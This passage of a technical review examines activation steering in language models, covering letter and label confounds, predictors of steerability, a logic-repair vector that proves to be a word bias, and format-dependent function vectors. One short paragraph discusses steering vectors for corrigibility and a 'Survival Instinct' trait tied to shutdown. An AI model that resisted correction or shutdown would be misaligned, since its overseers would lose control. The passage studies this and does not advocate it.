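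The answer letter accounts for a large part of each difference. In Panickssery and colleagues' two-dimensional plots of the activations, A and B were always separate, while the two sides of the trait separated only from about a third of the way through the layers. If A is the matching answer in half the questions, the letter difference is added as often as it is subtracted, so it cancels. If A is the matching answer in 60% of them, a fifth of the letter difference stays in v. Assigning the letters by coin toss in 250 questions still typically leaves about 6% of it.

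The table gives results for four of the traits in the 7-billion-parameter model. The first three columns of numbers are the average probability of the matching letter on 50 new questions. The last three are GPT-4's ratings, out of 10, of how strongly free-text answers showed the trait.

| Trait | Letter, v subtracted | Letter, no steering | Letter, v added | Text, v subtracted | Text, no steering | Text, v added |
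|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to its goals) | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Myopia (preferring a smaller reward now) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

The corrigibility and myopia vectors changed the ratings of free text, which has no answer letters, so they must contain more than a preference for a letter. The evidence for the other two vectors is weaker. Adding the sycophancy vector made the sycophantic option less likely, though it slightly raised the free-text rating. The refusal vector changed the choice of letter but did not change the free-text ratings.

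A vector's name can also be misleading. The "Survival Instinct" vector points towards accepting shutdown. Under the rating instructions, an answer that expresses comfort with being switched off scores 10, and a model steered towards the "trait" wrote "feel free to unplug me" to the user.

### Steering that backfires on individual questions

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked behind these averages. They built vectors from 40 datasets for Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, both now old models, and measured the effect on each question separately. Their measure uses logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities:

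m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

They varied the vector's strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to m. The line's slope is the steerability, and a negative slope means that adding the vector pushes the model away from the trait. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes.

Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters, and "Yes" and "No" where those were the options, but the vectors still worked better when the answer matching the behaviour was a particular letter. That letter was B in a dataset about accepting neutral changes of goal and A in one about self-awareness. Steering towards "Yes" was generally easier than steering towards "No". These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

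A vector can raise m on average and still lower it on half the questions. Suppose that adding the vector raises m by e through the trait, and also raises the logit of A relative to B by b. Then m changes by e + b when A is the matching answer and by e − b when B is. With e = 0.5 and b = 1, the changes are +1.5 and −0.5, which average +0.5 if each answer matches on half the questions. This would give two clusters of questions, one with negative changes, as Tan and colleagues saw in some of their least steerable datasets.

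The reason b survives balancing is less obvious. A plausible explanation is that balancing removes the letter difference from the sum without making the remainder orthogonal to the direction the model uses to choose a letter. The trait's own features may overlap with that direction. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) builds a steering vector for answer position, also from a difference of means, to shift a model from favouring one option letter to favouring another.

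*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) deals with the letter at the scoring stage, using the probability of the matching option, whichever letter or token stands for it. This is sensible, but averaging these scores over balanced questions hides b without removing it from the vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) is stricter. It fixes the direction, layer, token position and strength before trying any of the test answer encodings, and compares the direction with random vectors of the same length. A vector that depends on particular letters should fail this test.

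Tan and colleagues also found that the same datasets tended to be steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This may be because some traits are hard for any model to represent as a direction. But both models were given the same questions, so any confound in the wording could also have contributed to the correlation.

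### Seven prompt formats for one behaviour

Perhaps better prompts would produce better vectors. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried this on 36 of the datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat, 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. Their prompts combined up to three parts:

- the answer already filled in, as in the original recipe
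- an instruction to show the trait, or to avoid it
- five worked examples that show the trait, or avoid it

Each prompt used one or more of three parts (an instruction, examples and a filled-in answer), which gives seven prompt types. When the answer was not filled in, the activation was read at the last token of the prompt, and the positive and negative prompts differed in their instruction or examples instead of their final letter. The test questions had the same format for all seven types.

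Every prompt type shifted the average in the intended direction, and none was clearly the best. About a third of test questions moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 29% to 43% depending on the prompt type, and from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. A vector unrelated to the trait should move about half the questions the wrong way, so the vectors did no better than that on the worst datasets.

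The vectors differed much more than their average effects. Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosines ranging from 0.07 (almost a right angle) to 0.86. The most similar vectors, with cosines of 0.61 to 0.86, came from prompts that had a filled-in answer plus an instruction, examples or both. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because with 200 or more questions, repeated samples of one prompt type gave vectors with cosines above 0.99. The prompt format therefore changed what the vector contained, even though the behaviour and the questions stayed the same.

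Braun's longer study of these experiments also shows that two vectors can increase a trait by the same amount on average while working on different questions. Across datasets, the success of one prompt type often had a correlation above 0.8 with the success of another. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and vectors from the five-example prompts were negatively correlated with many of the others.

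### Two predictors of success

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector will steer. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine between the difference for each question and the final vector:

agreement = mean of cos(dᵢ, v)

The second is separability along the difference-of-means line, which runs through the average positive activation and the average negative one. Each activation has a position on this line. If the positions have means m₊ and m₋ and variances s₊² and s₋², then

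d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

d′ is the gap between the two groups' means, measured in standard deviations. For normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold halfway between the means puts about 2% of activations on the wrong side when d′ = 4, and 31% when d′ = 1. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ were each associated with larger effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way.

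Braun also found that the individual differences were about twice as long as v for the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long for the least steerable ones. Since v is the average of the differences, their average component along v equals the length of v. If the differences are all about equally long, agreement is roughly one divided by this ratio, which gives 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and under 0.25 for the least. In squared length, v then accounts for about a quarter of a typical difference in the best case and less than a sixteenth in the worst. So v leaves out most of what differs between two answers to a question, even when it steers well.

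The predictors also work on newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models on 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (total variance of the positives + total variance of the negatives)

Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. For directional agreement, the range was 0.63 to 0.82.

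### Low agreement and nonlinear structure

Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly, and suggests that models represent such behaviours nonlinearly. The seven prompt types would then give seven linear approximations to one nonlinear representation. This would explain why their directions differ and why steering fails on some datasets whichever prompt type is used. Steering these behaviours would also require changing each activation differently instead of adding the same vector to all of them.

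This may be right, but Braun inferred the nonlinearity without fitting a nonlinear representation, and calls the findings correlational. A behaviour could also be a mixture of several ordinary linear features, with different questions activating different ones. Each of the seven vectors could contain some of the trait plus whatever else its format introduced.

Even the answer letter could lower agreement. Suppose that every difference is the same trait vector t plus or minus a letter vector L, which is at right angles to t and four times as long. With balanced letters, v equals t, but the agreement is only 1/√17, or 0.24. This is about as low as in the least steerable datasets, even though one direction fits the trait perfectly. Computing agreement separately for questions whose matching answer is A and those whose matching answer is B would reveal the letter's effect, because agreement would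 rise to 1 within each group.

Braun's probe results are inconclusive. In a weakly steerable dataset, the positive and negative activations overlapped along v, but Fisher's discriminant separated them completely. Braun measured this separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the discriminant, so it may just be overfitting.

Bhattarai and Alhanai offer some indirect evidence from estimates of how many dimensions the individual differences spread over. These estimates predicted steerability poorly, correlating negatively with it for the personality datasets but positively for the truthfulness and safety ones. Only the negative correlation fits the expectation that behaviours with a complicated geometry spread over more dimensions and steer worse.

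### High agreement and consistent confounds

High agreement can come from a confound that is present in every pair, although it is often taken as a sign that the vector has captured the behaviour. For example, if every positive prompt opens with an instruction to show the trait, and every negative prompt with the opposite instruction, the wording differs in the same way each time. Braun found higher agreement with such prompts. When they had no filled-in answer, vectors from only 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector for most datasets. These prompts still didn't produce vectors that steered better than the rest. Braun notes that the comparison may be somewhat unfair to them, because the test format matched the prompts with filled-in answers.

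Bhattarai and Alhanai tried to check whether their predictors measure recovery of the right direction. They generated artificial activations with a known target feature and many background features, and computed v in 6,000 runs. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between v and the target. They drew the background features from the same distribution for both classes, so the artificial data had no consistent confound. The result shows that SNR measures how much random noise is left in v.

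The earlier worked example with the formatting cue shows the effect of a confound. In the first column below, the cue has the same average in positives and negatives. In the second, the averages differ, as before. The pairs are random.

| Measure | Same format | Format differs by class |
|---|---|---|
| Directional agreement | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| d′ along v | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| SNR | 0.45 | 2.27 |
| Cosine of v with the concept | 1 | 0.45 |

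All three predictors improve sharply while the direction gets worse. They may still predict steering success correctly if the same cue raises scores on the test questions. A low score is therefore a good reason to expect a vector to steer badly, but a high score doesn't show what the vector steers towards. Testing this for sycophancy would require questions in which the agreeing option avoids the user's words and the disagreeing option repeats them.

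## A vector that seemed to repair logical reasoning

Logic problems have an answer key, so a vector that improves a model's logic should be easier to check than one for sycophancy. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, August 2026) describes a vector that seemed to do this, computed by subtracting the model's mean activation on problems it failed from its mean activation on problems it solved. Adding the vector raised accuracy to 100% on the problems the model had failed. Further tests suggest that the vector mostly changed which word the model wrote, rather than improving its reasoning.

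### The failure and the apparent repair

Each problem has a premise and a hypothesis. The model writes a short justification and then answers "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, or "contradiction" if the premise rules it out. The main model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about 1 billion parameters.

| Inference | Correct answer | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is Bob's friend, so Bob is Alice's friend | entailment | 9,374 | 99.7% |
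| Alice is taller than Bob and Bob than Charlie, so Alice is taller than Charlie | entailment | 2,053 | 100% |
| Alice is married to Bob, so she is married to herself | contradiction | 2,869 | 0% |
| Alice is next to Bob and Bob next to Charlie, so Alice is next to Charlie | contradiction | 2,088 | 0% |

The model answered "entailment" almost every time. The answer key for the last row is doubtful. Three people at a small round table all sit next to each other, so the premise leaves the hypothesis open rather than ruling it out. The failure is clearer in the marriage problems.

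Yuan and Vlachos tested 18 models with up to 9 billion parameters, and 12 of them recognised fewer than 1% of contradictions. Five of those 12 also got over 90% of the valid inferences wrong. Since there were only two possible answers, failing on both contradictions and valid inferences suggests that these five rarely gave a usable answer. The other seven accepted valid inferences but missed contradictions.

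To repair the reasoning, they took the vector from layer 13 of Llama's 16 layers, scaled it to length 1 and added it at strength 1.5 during generation. They first added it only on the contradiction problems, where accuracy rose to 100% in all four models they steered. This could not harm valid inferences, because they had switched the vector off for those. They intended this setup as a best case, since using it requires knowing in advance which problems contain contradictions.

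### The label-outcome confound

If a model gets every problem with one answer label right and every problem with the other label wrong, separating its successes from its failures also separates the problems by label. Yuan and Vlachos call this the label-outcome confound. They describe their two pools of examples in two incompatible ways, and the sign of the vector depends on which description is correct.

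In the main text, nearly all the successes are "entailment" answers to valid inferences, and nearly all the failures are on contradiction problems. The vector is then the average for valid inferences minus the average for contradictions, so it must contain whatever distinguishes the two correct labels. Adding it should push the model towards "entailment", if anything, but the steered model moved towards "contradiction".

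In an appendix, both pools contain 100 contradiction problems. The successes come from prompts with worked examples, and the failures come from ordinary prompts. The subtraction then leaves

v ≈ mean(h when the model writes "contradiction") − mean(h when it writes "entailment")

plus anything that the worked examples added. Only this version has the right sign, and the formula in the main text has the opposite one. In both versions, an example's pool determines its label, so the subtraction can't separate better logic from a preference for a word.

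A preference for a word is easy to install near the end of a model. The model scores each possible next word by multiplying the final activation with an output vector u for that word. Adding αv to the final activation changes the gap between the two answers by about

α v · (u_contradiction − u_entailment)

whatever the problem says. At layer 13, the remaining layers make this only approximate, but the vector can still act much like a fixed bonus for one word.

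### Cross-Rule Transfer

Tests for side effects often use unrelated tasks such as trivia. These would miss a bonus for "contradiction", because that word is never a candidate answer. Yuan and Vlachos therefore propose a test on problems that use the same labels, called Cross-Rule Transfer:

1. Find kinds of problems that the unsteered model answers with at least 95% accuracy.
2. Add the vector on all of these problems.
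3. Measure the accuracy again, count the false answers that use the target label, and check that the change is statistically significant.
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or more, classify the vector as a repair of the model's reasoning. If it drops significantly and most errors use the target label, classify the vector as a label override.

On 500 valid inferences, Llama's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. False "contradiction" answers rose from 2 to 298, which accounts for every error. Five separate samples of 500 gave similar results. Using the first principal component instead of the difference of means reduced accuracy to 44.2%. A vector built from failures on MNLI, a large collection of more natural inference problems, reduced accuracy to 35.4% on problems the model had previously handled.

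This result comes from one small model. Gemma also qualified for the test with 98.9% on valid inferences, but there is no transfer result for it. The Qwen model started at 45.2%, far below the threshold, and its vector raised accuracy to 74.2% by pushing answers towards "entailment". Yuan and Vlachos present the Qwen result only as supporting evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with their report that steering Qwen brought accuracy on contradiction problems to 100%.

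### The controls

The most direct comparison is with a direct logit bias, which adds a constant to the score of one answer and leaves the activations alone. Yuan and Vlachos used a constant of 3.0, chosen to match the vector's effect on the scores. When they added it only on contradiction problems, it also reached 100% with no side effects. They then tried both methods on 100 problems from each of three other reasoning benchmarks:

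| Benchmark | Llama, unsteered | With the vector | With the logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SpartQA (spatial relations) | 71% | 29% | 29% |
| ProntoQA (chains of deductions) | 54% | 46% | 46% |

The accuracies before and after steering add up to 100% in every row because the model went from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction". This makes the exact match less impressive, since anything that makes the model always answer "contradiction" would produce the same last two columns.

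The researchers got better evidence by varying when they added the vector. Adding it only at the final label still raised accuracy on the contradiction problems to 100%, while adding it only during the written justification corrected none of them. If the vector improved the model's reasoning, adding it during the justification should have had some effect.

A single shuffled vector is a weak control because its effect should depend on the shuffle. Yuan and Vlachos assigned successes and failures to the two pools at random, and the resulting vector still raised accuracy on contradiction problems from 0% to 100%. They attribute this to the label-outcome confound. But random assignment should cancel most of the label difference between the pools, as it does for answer letters assigned by coin toss. With 100 examples per pool, about 7% of the difference typically remains, with a random sign. Scaling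 the vector to length 1 could amplify that remainder, but about half of all shuffles should then push towards "entailment" and fail to improve accuracy on these problems.

The researchers also moved the Llama vector into Qwen. Llama's activations have 2,048 numbers and they report 3,584 for Qwen's, so they ran both models on the same 1,000 texts and fitted a matrix W that predicts Qwen's activations from Llama's. They then multiplied the Llama vector by W to get a vector for Qwen. This vector raised accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%, although 17 answers that had been correct became wrong. Using a random matrix had no effect. Fitting W on Wikipedia text instead of logic problems gave an accuracy of 95.2%.

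They take this to suggest that the two models represent the answer labels in similar ways. However, W would carry over any feature that both models represent linearly, including a real feature for contradiction, so the transfer doesn't rule out a repair. It is also unclear which model received the vector. The developer, Qwen, lists 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers for the 9-billion-parameter model. Yuan and Vlachos describe 40 layers and in one place name a 7-billion-parameter version.

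Steering Llama at layer 2 raised accuracy from 63.4% to 78.9% but made 3,465 correct answers wrong. This fits the idea that the vector works best near the output. A middle layer would have been a more useful comparison.

### Missing logic or a misplaced threshold

At strength 1.5, the vector corrected every contradiction problem and left 40.4% of valid inferences right, so the average accuracy over the two kinds rose from about 50% to 70%. If the vector adds a fixed bonus to the score for "contradiction", it changes the answer whenever the model's lead for "entailment" is smaller than the bonus. The lead would then have been smaller than the bonus on every contradiction problem but larger on about 40% of the valid inferences. A fixed bonus could not have raised the average if the model scored both kinds alike, so the unsteered model would already have favoured "entailment" less on contradictions,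 though perhaps only because a sentence like "Alice is married to Alice" is unusual.

A smaller bonus might separate the two kinds of problem better, but the evidence is conflicting. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restores performance on contradictions without destroying it on valid inferences. But they also report 100% accuracy at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, compared with 69.6% for the unsteered model and 68.3% at 1.5. An appendix says the perfect scores are for contradiction problems, but the 69.6% is the unsteered accuracy on both kinds together. If the perfect scores also cover both kinds, the same vector would pass Cross-Rule Transfer at a lower strength.

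Signal detection theory separates discrimination (how well answers distinguish true cases from false ones) from the criterion (how much evidence it takes to give a particular answer). *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) measured both while steering a vision-language model that rated building damage. Adding a fear direction moved the criterion from 1.354 to −0.161, so the model gave the "Red" rating much more readily. Discrimination fell from 1.521 to 1.028, but the overall score (macro-F1) still rose by 0.174 because the unsteered model had rarely used "Red", the correct rating for 37 of the 65 cases.

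A model can also reach a correct judgment internally and then fail to express it. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction for entailment from a harder set of inference problems. When they negated the question, the direction's AUC fell to 0.504, about what guessing would give. They ran the same problems under different instructions and found the few directions along which the activations changed most consistently. Removing those directions raised the AUC to 0.827, as high as for a direction fitted to the negated question.

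This method repairs a detector, not the model's answers. The models tested also had at least 7 billion parameters, so a 1-billion-parameter Llama may not have a hidden judgment to recover. Jang and colleagues also found that, on tests of whether a proposed answer was correct, the instructions barely affected the direction halfway through the model but disrupted it in later layers. Layer 13 of 16 is late in the model, where a vector is more likely to pick up how the model has to answer.

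One of the four steered models, a DeepSeek model, may have had this kind of problem. It rarely gave answers in the required format, and its accuracy on the three other benchmarks was 0%, 0% and 6%. With the vector, it scored 100%, 100% and 94%. Yuan and Vlachos say that the vector forced the model to output a label that happened to be correct. But a model that always outputs the same label can't score 100% on problems with two different correct answers. Either the vector helped the model output answers it could already compute, or there was an error in the scoring.

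### Possible repairs to the vector

Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the labels within each pool, removing the part of the vector that affects the label scores, or swapping the labels in the training examples. They tried none of these. Balancing would be difficult for Llama because it requires valid inferences that the model misclassifies as contradictions, and the model misclassified only about 30 of 11,427.

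Gao, Peng and colleagues tried similar repairs on other tasks in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. In their main task, the model judges whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given context. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. They built vectors with the letters A, B and C assigned to these answers in one order, then changed the order. On average over four models, the vectors pushed more towards the old letter than towards the intended meaning. The same happened on MNLI, although in the Qwen model the vectors pushed more towards the meaning.

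To remove the letter component, they identified the directions that most affect the choice of letter. The part of the vector along these directions made up only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing this part almost eliminated the letter effect, but the remaining vector didn't steer any better towards the intended meaning, so projecting out the label may leave nothing useful.

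Averaging vectors from all six letter assignments worked better. It reduced letter-following in all four models, and Llama and Gemma switched from following the letter to following the meaning. But the averaged vector still didn't help the models tell the chef from the engineer, and their accuracy at ranking such pairs was 0.25 to 0.73 percentage points lower than with random vectors. With the letter confound removed, the vector generally pushed the models towards one verdict.

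### What passing the test would prove

A vector that passes Cross-Rule Transfer leaves the tested answers intact at the tested strength. A weak label bias can also pass if the model is confident enough about the problems it already solves, so the test's fourth step is wrong to conclude that a passing vector repairs the model's reasoning. For Llama, the correct answer to all the problems it already solved was "entailment". A stricter test would also include new kinds of contradictions and check whether the model gets better at telling the labels apart. A vector that fails could still contain a useful component along with a label bias strong enough to hide it.

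Success-minus-failure vectors have given mixed results on tasks that a model can't solve by always giving the same label. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a number puzzle. By the end of a solution, probes could predict whether it would be correct with an AUC of about 0.94. But none of the directions the researchers tried, including differences of means and directly optimised vectors, consistently improved the solutions.

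In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) had more success with school maths problems. They computed the difference of means between correctly and incorrectly answered problems in individual attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Steering a small selection of heads raised accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across three models. These vectors also change how an answer begins. Correct answers often opened with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign, and they chose heads that favoured the openings of correct answers. But here the new opening leads the model to write a few lines of working before it answers, and the working often corrects the result.

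## One concept extracted from different prompt formats and media

If a vector for "antonym" encodes the relation between opposites, it should be much the same whether it comes from English word pairs, French word pairs or a multiple-choice quiz. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this on four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The vectors it examined changed almost completely with the format. But those vectors were not differences of means, so the result does not apply directly to difference-of-means directions.

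### Function vectors

A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads. Adding it to the residual stream can make the model perform a task that the prompt doesn't specify.

Opiełka and colleagues used seven relations between words: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Their open-ended prompts, written in English and in French, contain five worked examples, such as "resistant" paired with "susceptible", followed by a new word. Their multiple-choice prompts contain three solved questions with lettered options, followed by a fourth question, and end after the opening bracket of its answer. They used 50 prompts per format for each relation.

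They chose the heads by activation patching:

1. Run the model on intact prompts and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Scramble the examples in a prompt, so that "house" goes with "cold" and "eagle" with "small".
3. Run the scrambled prompt with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average the rise over relations and formats, and rank the heads by it.

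The function vector for a given relation and prompt format is the sum of the average outputs of the top heads. The steering tests used between one and five heads.

### Representational similarity analysis

They also ranked the heads by how consistently each head represents a relation across formats, using representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. For every pair of prompts, they measured the cosine between a head's two outputs and labeled the pair 1 if the prompts share a relation and 0 if they don't. The head's score is the rank correlation between the cosines and the labels.

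An antonym prompt and a synonym prompt in each of two formats give four prompts, which make six pairs. Suppose a head's output is the sum of a relation part and a format part, and the parts for the two relations and two formats are all at right angles to one another. In head A, the relation part has length 3 and the format part has length 1. In head B, the lengths are reversed.

| Pairs of prompts | Mark | Cosine, head A | Cosine, head B |
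|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation, different format (2 pairs) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Same format, different relation (2 pairs) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Both different (2 pairs) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RSA score | | 0.87 | 0 |

Head B scores 0 even though its relation part is the same in both formats. RSA therefore finds heads in which the relation is the largest part of the output, and can miss heads that encode the relation but have a larger format signal.

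Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the top-scoring heads and called the results "concept vectors". "Format-invariant vectors" is a clearer name, since people use "concept vector" for almost any direction.

### Antonyms in three formats

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Within a format type they were very similar, with an average cosine of 0.90 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The format-invariant vectors grouped by relation instead of format, though their within-format cosine of 0.55 suggests that they kept some format information. The grouping by relation is partly expected, because the attention heads were selected for it using representational similarity analysis (RSA).

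The two rankings shared none of their top five heads in any model, and at most four of their top 20. Among the top 100, they shared 28 heads in the smaller Llama and 39 in the smaller Qwen. The sets are mostly different, but they overlap more than chance would produce. Two random sets of 100 from the smaller Llama's 1,024 heads would share about 10.

Steering is better evidence because its results don't follow from how the heads were selected. Each test prompt contained three examples of one relation, then two English-to-French translations, then a new word. Without steering, the models tended to translate the new word. For "salty", the larger Llama assigned a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the tokens whose probability each antonym vector raised most, in percentage points.

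| Source of the vector | Function vector | Format-invariant vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet". So the French function vector carried both the antonym relation and French, which makes it a composite direction. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the output towards French almost as strongly as those from French prompts. They seem to encode something like "answer in a foreign language".

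Across all relations, function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched but often lost it when they didn't, especially if they came from multiple-choice prompts. Format-invariant vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. They did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples, so they seem able to strengthen a task that is already in the prompt but not to introduce one.

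A vector can therefore cause a behaviour in one format without representing the concept independently of format. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from comparing worked examples with instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Function vectors from both kinds of prompt improved performance, but only 4 to 7 of their top 20 attention heads were the same.

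I wouldn't take the split between causal and format-invariant heads as a general rule, though.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for attention heads whose outputs translate into words that describe the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and worked examples. Inserting their average outputs while the model processed prompts that didn't state the task raised accuracy, and outputs taken from instructions and from examples had similar effects.

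### What carries over to differences of means

A function vector of this kind is an average of activations with nothing subtracted, so it includes the constant part that all activations share and whatever is common to every prompt in its format.

Head B's outputs have cosines of 0.9 within a format and 0.1 across formats, much like those of the function vectors. Subtracting its average output on synonym prompts from its average on antonym prompts, separately in each format, cancels the format part. The two differences are identical, with a cosine of 1. Function vectors from different formats could therefore be nearly perpendicular even if the difference of means is the same in every format.

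They fit equally well with a relation part that does change. Opiełka and colleagues argue that cosine similarity should have revealed a shared concept, but in head B it hardly does. Subtracting each format's average over all seven relations before comparing the vectors would distinguish between the two possibilities. One of their results suggests that the formats share something. Pasting a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into scrambled open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23. In the opposite direction, the largest rise was 0.02.

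A difference of means also captures the prompt format when the contrast set doesn't share it. If the positive examples are quizzes and the negative ones are ordinary sentences, for example, the difference includes the opening bracket. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) builds function vectors by subtracting each head's average over a general body of text from its average on the task. This difference of means removes the constant part for those heads, but it should leave most of the format in, because general text is rarely laid out like the task prompts.

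The direction is much more stable when both sides of the contrast share a format. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed differences of means for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as comforting and tormenting, from stories that language models had written in matched pairs. They presented the same stories in five ways, including as bare text, a user's message and an assistant's reply. The average cosine similarity between vectors from different presentations ranged from about 0.90 to 0.98 across three model families.

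This is a mild test, since the stories didn't change and only their tokens went into the averages. If the surrounding text shifted both averages equally, the cosines would be 1, so it must also slightly alter how the model represents the concept. Concepts about the manner of a response, such as verbosity, changed most, while comforting versus tormenting was among the most stable.

Scherbakov and colleagues also compared vectors from different groups of stories. The median cosine was about 0.95 between one language and the other four, 0.92 between one genre and the other nine, and 0.87 between the two models that wrote the stories. Sampling noise can't explain the 0.87, because vectors from two random halves of the stories had a cosine above 0.99. Each model probably portrays a concept and its opposite in its own way, and such differences are confounds. Vectors from one model's stories still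 classified the other model's stories with an AUC above 0.99, so a classification test would not have revealed the difference between the vectors.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed function vectors as differences of means, subtracting activations on prompts without examples from activations on prompts with them. He used eight wordings for each of 12 tasks, such as "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =". In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors gave 74% accuracy both on their own wording and on the other seven. The largest drop in that model was for English-to-Spanish translation, from 83% to 66%. The antonym wordings were all open-ended English, so the antonym result doesn't test the change that most affected Opiełka's vectors.

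Braun extracted behaviour vectors from different prompt types and found cosine similarities as low as 0.07. However, changing the prompt type also changed what differed between the positive and negative examples.

### Sentences and pictures

Changing the medium is a harder test than changing the wording. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that each use one set of weights to generate both text and images token by token. They made 100 pairs in each medium for each of eight concepts.

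A text pair is two sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with the activation read at the last word. For an image pair, an image editor changed a generated picture towards each pole of the concept, with instructions to preserve everything else. The activations were averaged over all the image tokens. Every pair was inspected by hand, and the failed edits, which were fewer than 5%, were replaced.

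They then added each vector to the tokens of the other medium. A Gemini model judged whether the steered or unsteered outputs showed more of the concept. The table gives the transferred vector's score divided by the score of a vector from the target medium, averaged over models and layer ranges. A value of 1 means both vectors steered equally well.

| Concept | Text vector on images | Image vector on text |
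|---|---|---|
| Sad or happy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Young or old | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Clean or dirty | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Peaceful or chaotic | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Small or large | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Far or near | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Blue or red | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The first column overstates how well text vectors steer images compared with image vectors. Image vectors steered images poorly in Emu3.5 and Liquid, so text vectors could easily match them. The researchers also set the maximum strength on images 1.5 to 3.3 times as high for text vectors as for image vectors, because the outputs tolerated stronger steering. On text, they tested both kinds of vector over the same range of strengths, so the second column is the fairer comparison.

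The vectors for left and right failed in almost every test, usually even within one medium, possibly in part because averaging over all the image tokens discards much of the information about where things are in the picture. The size vector transferred from text to images, but poorly from images to text. In a separate test, a vector for camera height steered images cleanly but barely affected text. It raised the probability of "below" after "The shot was taken from" from 3.7% to 12.8%, but did not make it the most likely word.

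Subtraction explains how a direction can transfer between media that the model represents very differently. In UniAR's middle layers, the average happy image was 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. That offset between media is the same for happy and sad, so it cancels when the sad average is subtracted from the happy average within each medium. The happy-minus-sad vectors for images and sentences had a cosine of 0.47.

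Transfer also rules out some confounds. If the text vector for emotion encoded only the difference between the words "happy" and "sad", it should not have changed the faces in pictures. But transfer can fail to rule out associations that hold in both media. For example, the instruction for "chaotic" images asked for clutter, knocked-over objects and crowds, which may also be associated with chaos in text.

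Applying a vector in another medium can reveal associations that don't appear in its original medium. Zeng and colleagues made a vector from English sentences and their French translations. It switched the language of text answers, and in images it produced mansard roofs, Art Nouveau posters and more feminine-looking people. We can't tell from the images alone whether the vector contains these associations or the model supplies them when the vector pushes it towards "French".

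### The same effect from different directions

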